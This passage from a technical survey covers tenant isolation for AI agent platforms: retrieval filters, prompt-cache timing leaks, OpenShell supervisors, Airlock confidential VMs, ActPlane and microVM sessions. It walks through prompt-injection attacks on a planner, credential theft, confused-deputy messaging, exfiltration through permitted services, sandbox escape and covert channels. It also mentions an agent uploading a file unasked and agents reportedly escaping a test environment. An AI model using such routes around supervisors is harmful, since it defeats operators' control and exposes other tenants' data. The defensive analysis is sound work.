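{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit },

where *D* is the collection of documents, *θ* is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the access policy.

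Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may repeat anything it reads, so the platform has to filter documents before it assembles the model's context. The platform labels each document with its owner on arrival, checks whether the user may search the collection, and removes documents the user may not read. All tenants can then share one model, although the filter does not cover what the model learned in training.

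To test this, Arceo and Narsing gave three invented tenants 100 documents each and ran 300 searches in which one tenant looked for another's documents. Between 98% and 100% of these searches returned forbidden text without the filter, and none did with it. In another 90 searches, which contained injected instructions, the filter reduced the leak rate from 62–80% to zero. High leak rates without the filter were expected because the searches targeted forbidden documents. The zero rates with the filter follow from its design, as long as the labels are correct.

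The filter and login check added about 19 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. The filter worked equally well when the agent's loop ran on the client's machine, but a hostile tenant could alter that loop and skip the filtered search. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

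### A formal condition for tenant isolation

A zero leak rate does not mean that tenants have no effect on each other. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, offers a stricter criterion. Faramesh is a platform kernel whose decision depends on the proposed action *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*. Fatmi's independence condition requires that one tenant's policy and state have no influence on decisions about another. With *i* for North and *j* for South, it can be written as

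*D*ᵢ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ, *S*ⱼ) = *D*ᵢ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ, *P*′ⱼ, *S*′ⱼ)

for every action *A* that North proposes and any change to South's policy and state. If South's administrator edits a rule, North's requests must get the same answers as before.

A platform can easily violate this condition when it filters out repeated requests. Faramesh's kernel identifies repeats by a hash of the action and executes each action only once. In Fatmi's printed example, the hash covers the tool, address, subject and text of an email but not the tenant. If a shared platform computed its hashes this way and both firms sent the same reminder to the same supplier, it would treat the two emails as one request and send only one. Adding the tenant's name to the hash would solve the problem.

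Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, without a signed permit from the kernel, failed. The published bypass tests do not include one tenant posing as another.

The independence condition covers decisions, but tenants can also affect the data that a permitted action returns. Some search indexes first collect a fixed number of the best matches from all tenants and apply the filter afterwards. If South uploads thousands of similar documents, they can fill all those places. The filter then removes them, and North's search returns almost nothing. In Arceo and Narsing's test of such an index, the share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 text passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Indexes that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem.

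### Agents' long-term memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. If North and South shared a store of such notes, a planted sentence could remain there after the task that brought it in had ended. North's planner might save a note saying that every ledger needs a backup copy at the supplier's address, and South's planner might read it a week later and comply. The platform therefore has to let each planner read and write only its own tenant's notes. Arceo and Narsing also recheck permissions at each turn of a conversation, because text from earlier turns may no longer be permitted.

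*MMLA* (2026), a design for a learning system with a persistent memory, states the corresponding condition for stored data. Let *M* be the memory, *T*ₜ(*M*) the memory after a permitted operation by tenant *t*, and Obs what another tenant *t*′ can observe. Then

Obsₜ′(*T*ₜ(*M*)) = Obsₜ′(*M*).

MMLA gives each tenant a fixed part of the memory, so no tenant can push out another's data to gain space. This wastes any space a tenant doesn't use. The pen-and-paper proof applies to MMLA's own memory. It assumes a tenant can observe only the stored rows it is allowed to read, so it doesn't cover differences in response time.

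### Stored artifacts and messages between agents

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) presents a system that runs coding agents for several organisations and checks the files and messages they exchange. When an agent stores a file, the system gives it an address made up of the organisation's name and a hash of the file's contents. Agents can pass on this short address instead of the whole file. An agent from another organisation cannot open the file just by knowing its address, because a rule refuses such requests or refers them to a person.

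Zhao tested this with ten organisations that each stored a confidential file. An agent from another organisation made ten attempts to fetch a file or send a message, and Aegis OS refused them all. The attacks always succeeded against an unprotected shared folder used for comparison, as Zhao had designed them to. Ten calls in the developer's own test show that the rule works in the ordinary case, but they don't show that it withstands a determined attacker.

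Messages between planners need a check because South's planner can become a confused deputy too. In variant 1, the planted sentence could instruct North's planner to message South's planner and ask for a copy of the ledger "for reconciliation". South's planner is allowed to read that ledger, so if it complies, every data request passes the tenant filter and South's data leaves in the reply. The defaults in Aegis OS may not block such a message, because they automatically allow messages to any verified agent on the same workstation, and the list of agents spans organisations. A platform with competing customers should block messages between tenants unless both have agreed to them.

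A key that the planner never sees can create the same problem. Aegis OS keeps real keys outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing web requests. If it checked only the destination, a planner could use a GitHub key to publish private code there. Zhao therefore also limits each key to certain request types and paths. North's key could then work only for paths under `/ledgers/north/`. The system has to resolve each path before checking it, because `/ledgers/north/../south/` starts with the allowed prefix but leads to South.

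### Prompt caches on inference servers

Filters on data and messages do not cover the inference server. The server can save intermediate results from a prompt in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses these results and starts its answer sooner. Someone at North could guess how South's prompt begins, submit that text, and conclude from a fast answer that the guess was right.

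In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for shared prompt caches by comparing response times for prompts that should be cached with those for prompts that should not. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their users. After they notified the providers, several made changes, such as ending cache sharing between customer organisations.

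That change may not help on a shared agent platform. If the platform uses one account for all its tenants, the provider treats North and South as the same organisation. Their prompts probably also begin with the same standing instructions and list of tools. An attacker at North may know this text and would then have to guess only what follows it. The guess must match exactly, so the attack works best on text with few plausible versions, such as a standard request that names one of a dozen suppliers. A cap on model calls limits the number of guesses.

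A separate cache for each tenant would close this channel. The server would then have to process the shared instructions once per tenant, unless it kept a common cache for those instructions alone. Arceo and Narsing exclude cache and timing attacks from their threat model.

### A restricted view for a remote planner

Another approach is to send the inference server less information. In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider of the planning model follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from its input. Trusted local software therefore replaces each file with a short description. On a shared platform, the operator's own machines could run this software.

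PlanTwin creates the description in four steps. A small local model or a set of fixed rules determines what kind of file it is and what the planner could do with it. Other rules remove names, addresses and keys. Exact values become broad categories, such as "small" or "recent". The software then writes the result in a fixed format without free text. For North's invoice, it might produce:

```
{
  "object_id": "artifact_17",
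  "kind": "document",
  "semantic_class": "invoice",
  "sensitivity": "restricted",
  "freshness": "recent",
  "usable_for": ["extract_entry"]
}
```

The remote planner might respond with a plan to extract an entry from `artifact_17` and add it to the ledger. A local gatekeeper checks each step, carries it out on the real file and returns a similarly reduced result. The planted sentence never reaches the remote planner, but it could still mislead a local model that reads the invoice.

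Yu and colleagues tested four planning models on 60 invented tasks. They scored how well the operations in each plan matched the expected ones, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Planning model | Full context | Restricted view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 1% |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 3% |

The loss of less than 2.2% reported in the abstract comes from comparing PlanTwin with versions of itself that skip some of the privacy steps. Planning entirely with a small local model did much worse, with a best score of 0.567. Using a local model to describe the files for the restricted view added between 13 and 34 seconds per task on average, while fixed rules took less than a millisecond.

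The planner received none of the listed secrets, such as passwords and keys, but the descriptions can still reveal which file they refer to. In one test, an adversary who knew what 15 candidate files contained matched a full description to the right file 94.1% of the time. PlanTwin therefore gives each file a disclosure budget. Each detail uses points, for example 0.5 for the type of file and 3 for a link to another file, and the gatekeeper withholds further details once the budget is used up. With a quarter of the usual budget, the planning score fell to 0.513.

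The score measures only whether the planner picked suitable operations, not whether the results were correct. A planner given only "invoice, recent, restricted" cannot detect that a supplier has charged ten times the usual amount, so North would need local software to check for that.

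## OpenShell and Airlock: a supervisor between the agent and the outside

Tenant filters protect South only if North's planner has no way around them. A WebAssembly module blocks the other ways around them by giving the planner only a few host functions, but the planner then cannot run a shell. OpenShell, an open-source runtime from the chip maker NVIDIA, lets a planner run ordinary Linux programs and puts a checking program called the supervisor between them and the outside. The earliest post in NVIDIA's *OpenShell* series is from March 16, 2026. On September 28, NVIDIA (2026) presented a larger Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes OpenShell.

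### The parts of OpenShell

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built their own system on OpenShell 0.1.2 and describe its parts:

- The gateway is the only part that users contact. North's administrator uses it to create an agent and supply its policy and keys.
- The supervisor decides what may leave the sandbox while the agent runs. The gateway starts one for each agent.
- The sandbox contains the agent, including the planner's loop and every program it starts.
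- The broker is a small process without special privileges. It also runs in the sandbox, where it starts the agent and forwards its network requests to the supervisor.

Another component, the compute driver, sets up the sandbox and the supervisor. It also blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. That channel is the mediated interface, and the supervisor acts as the platform kernel.

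### Where the supervisor runs

Descriptions of OpenShell's supervisor differ because NVIDIA moved it during 2026. The April version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a proxy inside the sandbox that checked outgoing connections. The May version describes a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process.

By the September launch, the supervisor had moved out of the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes a supervisor paired with each sandbox, and NVIDIA now says enforcement takes place outside the agent's workload. In November, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that the sandbox and supervisor run in separate environments, such as two containers. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* mentions no change to this arrangement in its entry for version 0.1.7, released on November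 3, so this appears to be the current design.

The move matters if the agent breaks the restrictions inside its own container. In the spring design, the agent could then have reached the supervisor's memory, which held the policy and the real keys. In the current design, it would also have to get into another container to reach that memory. Both containers normally share an OS kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can still expose the supervisor.

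### Landlock and one file read

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel blocks any other file access. Neither the process nor any program it starts can lift these restrictions, but both can add more.

In simplified notation, North's policy might look like this:

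```
files:
  read_only:    /usr, /work/invoices
  read_write:   /work/scratch
network:
  destination:  ledger.example, port 443
  methods:      GET, POST
  path:         /ledgers/north/
  key:          NORTH_LEDGER_KEY
```

The broker applies the file rules before it starts the loop. Suppose the planner then wants to read an invoice:

1. The loop makes a system call to open `/work/invoices/INV-2291.pdf` for reading.
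2. The OS kernel looks up the Landlock rules attached to the process and finds that `/work/invoices` is readable.
3. The kernel opens the file. If the loop had asked to write to it, the kernel would have returned an error.

In variant 1, if the planted sentence led the planner to try to access a file in `/work/south`, the kernel would refuse without involving the supervisor, because no Landlock rule permits it. Ideally, North's container would not contain that folder, and Landlock would only be a second barrier.

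Landlock checks a path when a process opens the file. A file that was already open when the restrictions took effect stays usable, so the broker must not pass the agent any open file it should not have.

### seccomp and one network request

seccomp, which IsolateGPT uses to limit its spokes, is a filter on system calls. For each call, a short program in the OS kernel receives the call's number and raw arguments. It can let the call through, refuse it or hand it to another process for a decision.

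The filter cannot check a connection's destination because the call contains only a pointer to it, and the filter cannot read the memory at that location. Another process therefore has to read the destination. If that process approves it and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the memory again. By then, another thread in the sandbox could have replaced the ledger server's address with an attacker's.

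Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a light sandbox that avoids this race. Its supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. OpenShell's supervisor also opens the connections itself. A request from North's planner goes through these steps:

1. The loop tries to connect to the ledger server. seccomp stops the call and hands it to the broker.
2. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor.
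3. The supervisor compares the destination with the policy. For web requests, it can also check the method and path, so it can allow reading through a service while blocking writing.
4. If the request passes, the supervisor adds North's key, opens the connection and relays the data. Otherwise, it refuses and logs the attempt.

In variant 1, a request for `/ledgers/south/` fails at step 3, but only if the supervisor can read the request, which the agent's software normally encrypts. In the April version, the proxy could decrypt this traffic if the operator enabled decryption and the agent's programs accepted a certificate from the proxy. Without decryption, the supervisor can read only the destination, which is the same for both firms' ledgers.

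A planner that took control of the broker could send any request. It would gain little, because the supervisor checks every request and the sandbox has no other network path.

The spring version also checked which program had opened a connection, and both the program and the destination had to match a rule, according to NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes*. North's administrator could let the invoice loop contact the ledger server while blocking a general download tool from doing so. This check is much weaker if the permitted program is a Python interpreter, because a script the model wrote would then count as the same program.

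### Keys that the agent never holds

The agent receives fake keys. When it puts one in a request, the supervisor checks the destination and whether the agent may use that key there, then substitutes the real key. A planted instruction to reveal the ledger key can therefore expose only the fake one.

In the April version, the agent sent model calls to a special address, `inference.local`. The proxy removed any key the sandbox had supplied, inserted the configured one and forwarded the request to the chosen inference server. Replacing the key also prevented the agent from using one planted in a document to send North's data to an attacker's account with the same model provider.

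A service can still reveal a real key in its reply. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a server that repeats the request's headers, including the key, in its answer, which the supervisor then relays to the agent. They suggest using keys that work only over a particular connection, or digital signatures, which prove identity without sending the secret.

Hiding the key also doesn't limit what the planner can do with it so, as in Aegis OS, the policy has to restrict the request types and paths for which the supervisor adds the key.

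### Which rules can change during a run

NVIDIA divides OpenShell's rules by when an operator can change them:

| What the rules cover | During a run |
|---|---|
| Files | Fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox |
| Process privileges and system calls | Fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox |
| Network connections | Changeable |
| Choice of inference server | Changeable |

The difference comes from where each check happens. The OS kernel attaches Landlock and seccomp rules to the running processes, and nobody can loosen them afterwards, so if North's agent needs another folder, the operator has to create a new sandbox. Network requests go to the supervisor, which can check the next request against a newer policy.

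Changing network rules, like PORTICO's temporary grants, is useful because an agent may need a permission for only part of a task. In Wang and Zheng's example, an agent needs network access to install software packages but should not have it while testing them.

The same flexibility allows mistakes during the run. In the May version, the supervisor kept its last valid configuration when it could not fetch a new one. North's agent can therefore keep working if the gateway fails, but a permission the administrator has just withdrawn also stays in force until the connection returns.

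HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* mentions that agents can also request additional network permissions from the supervisor. A person or another model may review these requests. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, a program that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that would exceed those limits. The prover can check only permissions that its model of the policy includes, so it cannot find an undocumented unsafe function in a permitted service.

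Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA claimed its platform could have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NVIDIA has reported a test of a much narrower case, in which agents tried to obtain write access to a protected code repository in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect.

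The result supports having a fixed check after the reviewer, but the check had to catch only one mistake. The test also covered only one protected resource, and NVIDIA ran it on its own product.

### Early rules bind, later rules restrict

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about how rules can change during a run. The agent can add rules, but they can only restrict it further. A privileged program loads the first rules before the agent starts, and these bind the agent and every process it launches. ActPlane enforces its policies in the Linux kernel through eBPF, which AgentKernel also uses.

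Each group of processes belongs to a domain *D*, and the rules of a domain are

Policy(*D*) = Policy(parent(*D*)) + Local(*D*).

Suppose the platform forbids North's agent from changing any file in `/work/invoices`. The planner may add a rule that its helper agent can write only to `/work/scratch`. It cannot remove the platform's rule for itself or the helper, and the rule it adds does not affect South's agent.

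This principle is harder to apply to rules with exceptions, which forbid an action unless some condition holds. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a rule forbids an agent to save a new version of a program until the tests have passed. If the agent could add a rule that made the condition appear true, it would weaken the original rule without deleting it. A checker in the kernel therefore rejects additions that would satisfy an inherited exception.

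If planted text takes over the planner completely, the planner can abandon its own restrictions, but the platform's rules still apply. OpenShell's network policy can become more permissive during a run, so it protects less well against a bad change. An operator could fix an outer limit before the agent starts and allow policy changes only within it. The policy prover can check a new policy against such a limit.

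ActPlane also distinguishes between preventing an action and responding after it, which AgentKernel leaves unclear. A `block` rule refuses the system call before it has any effect, while a `kill` rule ends the process afterwards, when a file may already have changed.

Like AgentKernel's hooks, ActPlane works in the OS kernel, so it can catch actions that tool-level authorisation misses. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which contained violations. It detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that worked on prompts or tool calls. Those systems detected almost nothing when the agent had hidden the forbidden action in a file that another program ran.

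The remaining misses came largely from the rules, which a model had translated from ordinary language. After the model revised its rules once in response to its mistakes, detection rose to 94.7%. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane wrongly interfered.

ActPlane's checks slowed a replay of agent activity by 1.9% with 32 active rules, and slowed compiling a Linux kernel by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. ActPlane does not protect against an attacker who takes over the OS kernel.

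### The price of a light boundary

Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock, which uses Landlock and seccomp without a container, added about 5 milliseconds to startup on a six-core workstation. A Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second to start and run the same command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. OpenShell normally starts containers too, so its startup time can't be estimated from Sandlock's figure.

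Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on how often the supervisor acts. Sandlock leaves fixed file rules to the kernel, and a database test showed no measurable slowdown. When the supervisor checked each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is again negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights and passed all ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions. The checks covered ordinary cases, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, but not attempts to break out of the sandbox. Wang and Zheng trust the OS kernel and recommend a microVM for hostile tenants on shared machines. They designed Sandlock for a developer's own computer, where a new sandbox may have to start dozens of times a minute.

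NVIDIA adds a second layer to OpenShell with Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor attached to the server and can quarantine them. NVIDIA says quarantining takes milliseconds, but HotHardware notes that the company has given few details of how it works.

### Two confidential virtual machines

Airlock, by researchers from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the supervisor behind a hardware boundary. This is meant to keep the policy in force even if an agent takes over the entire operating system it runs on.

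An ordinary virtual machine would separate the agent's kernel from the supervisor's, but the host could read both. The host is the physical machine's operating system together with the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine also protects its memory and processor state from the host. The hardware enforces this with help from trusted firmware, a small layer of software below the host. Omega, described in the next section, also builds on confidential virtual machines.

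Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, because sharing one would protect them from the host but not from each other. The workload machine contains the agent, its tools and the broker. The Airlock machine contains the gateway, the supervisor, the compute driver, and the software that serves files and keeps the log.

#### What the attacker may do

Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the agent from the start or manipulates it later, for example through a planted sentence. The attacker can escape the sandbox and take over the workload machine's kernel. Landlock and seccomp then no longer help, because the attacker controls the kernel that enforces them. The host may also be malicious and work with the agent.

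The trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. If these work correctly, Airlock guarantees that the policy still applies to all file and network requests, that the agent cannot read the real keys and that the host cannot read or change the traffic between the two machines.

If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine as well, those guarantees no longer hold. Only the log entries from before the takeover remain protected, because the Airlock machine continually copies the log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

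On a shared platform, North and South would each have their own pair of machines. An attacker who took over both of North's would gain North's keys and an unrestricted network connection. South's keys would stay in a separate machine, whose memory is protected even if the attacker also controls the host.

#### Attestation

The host starts both machines, so somebody has to check that it started the right software. Attestation makes this check possible. While a confidential virtual machine starts, the firmware computes a hash of its initial state, including its kernel. The firmware later includes this hash in a signed statement, so that others can compare the hash with the expected value.

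Each machine's communication policy identifies the other machine by its hash. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements. It then gives the two machines shared memory that nothing else can access, and prevents the workload machine from sharing any memory with the host. Nobody can change these policies afterwards. This applies ActPlane's principle to the connection between the machines.

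South, or a supplier's booking system, could use the signed statement to confirm that North's agent runs behind an Airlock machine with a known policy. Attestation shows only which software started, so an attacker could have taken over that software since, and the agent could still be dishonest.

#### The path of a request

Airlock gives the workload machine two devices for contact with the outside, one for network connections and one for files. Both connect to the Airlock machine.

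A network request first follows the usual OpenShell route from the agent to the broker. The workload machine's kernel then places the data in the shared memory and signals the Airlock machine through the firmware. The supervisor reads the request, checks it and opens the connection through a network card that belongs to the Airlock machine. The reply returns through the shared memory.

To access a file, the workload machine's kernel sends a request to the Airlock machine, where a policy engine decides whether to allow it. The workload machine's entire file system is a single folder on the Airlock machine's disk, and the file server does not follow links that lead out of that folder. If each tenant has a separate folder, North's agent cannot refer to South's files even if it fully controls its own kernel.

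The path rules within the folder are less robust. The policy engine applies different rules to different users, but it relies on the workload machine's kernel to identify the user. A hostile kernel could label the agent's request as coming from the system administrator. The engine would then apply the built-in administrator rules, without the narrower ones that North set for its agent.

Airlock reduces covert channels between the agent and the host but does not eliminate them. The host still has to respond when the workload machine reads certain device settings. An agent that cooperates with a malicious host could encode data in the values or timing of these requests, just as Lampson's service encoded data in file locks. Shared processor hardware provides more channels.

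#### What Airlock costs

When Abdollahi and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody sold a processor with the Arm extensions that Airlock needs. They tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing hardware in software. The measured times are therefore approximate, and the board lacked the hardware protection that the security argument requires.

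| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two virtual machines and back (median) | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| Message of 64 bytes and back | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Message of 256 KB and back | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Throughput of direct 4 KB file writes | Baseline | 13% lower |
| Throughput of direct file reads | Baseline | 3–6% lower |
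| Reads from the workload machine's cache | Baseline | Within 1% |
| Throughput of 4 KB writes, each forced to disk | Baseline | 35% lower |
| Average agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

The signals became faster because they no longer pass through the host. The socket tests use two processes in one virtual machine as the baseline, so they show how separating the supervisor from the agent affects performance. Short messages benefit from the fast signals, but large transfers are slower because the data has to pass between the machines. Throughput still stayed between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second, far more than a planner needs to exchange text with a model.

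According to the abstract, file performance drops by less than 15%, but this figure excludes writes that must reach the disk before the program continues, which took 2.5 times as long. That delay would slow a database that confirms every entry but hardly affect a planner that saves its notes occasionally.

The average for complete tasks comes from 12 tasks, each run six times with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Local work, such as commands and file access, took 33% longer with Airlock, but model calls accounted for more than 70% of the total time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster because the agent happened to take fewer steps, so differences of a few per cent are partly chance. The test did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

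The log adds a further delay because Airlock opens a new encrypted web connection only after the outside service has stored a record of it. Storing the record takes 259 milliseconds on average. Each task opened about 15 such connections, and the log raised the average task time to 95.0 seconds. From the destination in the record, an investigator could see that North's agent contacted the ledger server, but not which ledger it asked for.

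Memory may be a bigger problem for a platform with many tenants. In the tests, the Airlock machine used one processor core and one gigabyte of memory for one agent. With the same settings, a thousand agents would need a thousand gigabytes for their supervisors alone, although the tests did not include a search for the minimum.

#### How small the trusted part is

Airlock adds 629 lines to the firmware, and the agent can contact the Airlock machine through only two devices. But the Airlock machine runs a complete Linux kernel, which is far too large for the full analysis that Anderson's third criterion requires. By default, the kernel processes the agent's network data itself, because this was faster than using a separate process. A flaw in the kernel's network code could give the agent control of the machine that enforces its policy.

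Airlock's security analysis is theoretical, and its evaluation measures performance, not resistance to attack. The hardware boundary makes several known escape routes useless, such as taking over a kernel that two containers share. Attacks on real hardware are still needed to show how much harder Airlock is to break in practice.

### Why permitted services become part of the trusted computing base

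Airlock's guarantees don't cover denial of service or the misuse of services that the policy permits. The lack of protection against denial of service leaves variant 2 unsolved, because the policy allows every request the stuck planner makes. A malicious host can also stop running South's machines.

The second exclusion covers everything beyond the supervisor. The supervisor can check a request's destination and contents, but it cannot control what the receiving service does with the request. If South's protection depends on that service handling the request correctly, the service is part of the trusted computing base.

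If North's policy allows access to the ledger server without restricting the path, only the server's own tenant check protects South's data. If that check fails, the supervisor enforces the policy exactly as written and still delivers that data to North through two confidential virtual machines.

An allowed service can also let the planner reach servers that the policy blocks. Suppose North's agent is allowed to use a document converter that accepts any web address and downloads the file there. The planner cannot contact an attacker's server directly, but it can give the converter an address on that server with stolen data in it. The log shows only a connection to the converter.

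File-sharing services pose a different problem because anyone can open an account. A rule that permits the service's address also permits uploads to the attacker's account, and the planted sentence can include the key to that account. To block these uploads, the supervisor would have to reject any key except North's own, as OpenShell's April version did for model calls.

Each new permitted destination therefore adds software that the operator must trust and probably cannot inspect. How much trust a service needs depends on what it can reach. A converter that has no network access and handles one tenant's files at a time can do little harm to South, even if an attacker controls it, but a ledger server that holds both firms' records can expose all of them.

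## A separate virtual machine for each session

OpenShell normally runs North's and South's agents in containers that share an OS kernel. An operator can separate them more strongly by giving every session its own virtual machine. A session is a series of related requests, such as one accountant's conversation with the invoice agent.

### Which kernel answers a system call

Suppose North's planner runs a script that makes a system call to open an invoice. The type of isolation boundary determines which kernel handles the call.

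In a container, the call goes straight to the machine's OS kernel, which also serves South's container. If the code behind any of Linux's several hundred system calls has a serious flaw, a hostile script can exploit the flaw to take control of the kernel and then read South's memory. A seccomp filter can block the calls a program doesn't need, but the rest still reach the shared kernel.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel runs in user space, which means that it is an ordinary program without the privileges of the OS kernel. It answers most of the script's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the OS kernel. To reach South, an attacker would usually have to take over gVisor's kernel and then find another flaw that those few calls can trigger. The price is compatibility and speed, because gVisor has to imitate Linux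 and intercepting calls takes time.

In a microVM, a guest kernel that serves only that machine handles system calls. The processor confines the guest kernel to the virtual machine's memory. When the guest kernel reads from its virtual disk, a program on the host performs the read. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the virtual devices or the processor to escape the virtual machine. Most Linux programs run unchanged because the guest kernel is ordinary Linux.

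Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs. It leaves out most of the hardware that general-purpose virtual machines emulate, because a hostile guest can attack the code behind every virtual device. The guest gets little more than a network card, a disk and a serial console. The operator sets the number of virtual processors and the amount of memory before the machine starts, and can limit the rate of disk and network traffic. A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process, so a guest that breaks out of its virtual machine is still inside a sandbox. In their 2020 paper on Firecracker, Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon reported a startup time of under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of under 5 MB per machine.

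### Three agents in gVisor sandboxes

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three open-source agents on one machine, each in its own gVisor sandbox with its own permissions. OpenClaw had a Chrome browser. PicoClaw could run commands and use GitHub. Hermes Agent had a browser, a web crawler and a code execution environment that all ran outside its sandbox.

To execute code, Hermes sends it to another gVisor sandbox, which starts a container for it. Code that gains administrator rights there does not gain them on the host, and it does not run alongside Hermes's own files.

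PicoClaw's configuration file holds the GitHub key, and the other two agents' sandboxes do not contain that file. But all three agents use the same chat server. If OpenClaw sends PicoClaw a request to publish something on GitHub and PicoClaw complies, the separate sandboxes do not prevent the publication. In the demonstration, OpenClaw's settings disabled authentication and let it join any channel it was invited to. Perot and Chen warn against using these settings in a real deployment.

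OpenClaw also uploaded a screenshot of gVisor's website to a temporary hosting service, which nobody had asked it to do. Its own web interface could not display the image, so it returned a link instead. This was harmless because the website was public. If North's agent did the same with an invoice, it would put the invoice on a stranger's server, even with gVisor working as intended.

Perot and Chen ran everything in gVisor, including the browser and the inference server with its graphics processors. Running Docker inside gVisor required permission to send raw network packets, and one group of containers needed fixed network addresses because Docker's usual name lookup did not work.

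### The life of an AgentCore session

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers microVMs for agents as a hosted service called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. The accounting platform could upload its invoice agent and let AWS run each session in a separate microVM. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes the sequence:

1. The platform sends a request with a new session ID of at least 33 characters. AWS creates a microVM for it. According to AWS re:Post's *Minimizing startup latency with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, AWS then loads the agent's software and runs its startup code.
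2. Further requests with the same ID go to the same microVM. The agent still has the conversation in memory and its files on disk.
3. When the agent has no request or background task left, the session becomes idle.
4. AWS terminates the microVM after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, unless the platform has set other limits. It also does so if the platform requests it or the machine fails a health check. It then clears the machine's memory.
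5. If the platform uses the same ID again, AWS creates a new microVM for the session.

By default, nothing on the old machine survives. To keep data, the platform can add session storage, which is a folder that AWS attaches to the new machine, or it can save conversations in a separate service called AgentCore Memory. Destroying the machine does not remove planted text that the agent has saved in either place.

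The idle timeout does not reliably stop a stuck planner. AWS tracks requests itself, but it relies on the agent's software to report background tasks. In variant 2, a planner that keeps trying to open the damaged file in the background can count as busy until the eight hours are over. At one model call every ten seconds, it would make 2,880 calls. A new request with the same ID could then give it another eight hours.

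#### Matching sessions to users

AWS does not check which user a session belongs to, so the platform must, and a mistake there defeats the isolation. If a bug in the platform sends a request from North with South's session ID, AWS delivers it to South's microVM, where the agent answers with access to South's conversation and files. The platform should therefore look up the session ID from the accountant's verified login and never accept one from the browser or the planner, just as Baig and colleagues take the tenant from a signed token.

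#### Credentials inside the microVM

An agent on AgentCore acts under an execution role, an AWS identity with certain permissions. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can obtain this role's credentials from a local address. If the platform used one role for all sessions and that role could read every firm's ledger, the planted sentence in variant 1 could make North's planner fetch the credentials with a shell command and download South's ledger. The microVM would not prevent this, because the request goes to a storage service that the role is allowed to use.

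OpenShell avoids this exposure by giving the agent fake keys. On AgentCore, the platform can instead create a separate role for each tenant. Since October 2026, it can also use one role whose policy restricts each session to its own data, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The planner can still read the credentials, but it can no longer use them to open South's ledger.

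AWS also recommends placing a gateway in front of the agent to check who may call it and to filter requests and responses. These checks work only if callers can't reach the agent any other way, so the platform has to configure the agent to accept requests only from the gateway. This is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run.

Each microVM also contains a small management server that can provide a shell. A tool that fetches any web address might let the planner reach this server through the machine's own local address. AWS says the damage would stay within the session, but it could disrupt that session. The tool should therefore refuse local addresses.

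#### Limits that tenants share

AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a maximum of two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory per session. In November 2026, AWS added an option to V2, the newer version of its platform, that lets the operator choose a baseline between 0.25 processors with 1 GB and two processors with 8 GB. A session can temporarily use up to four times its baseline.

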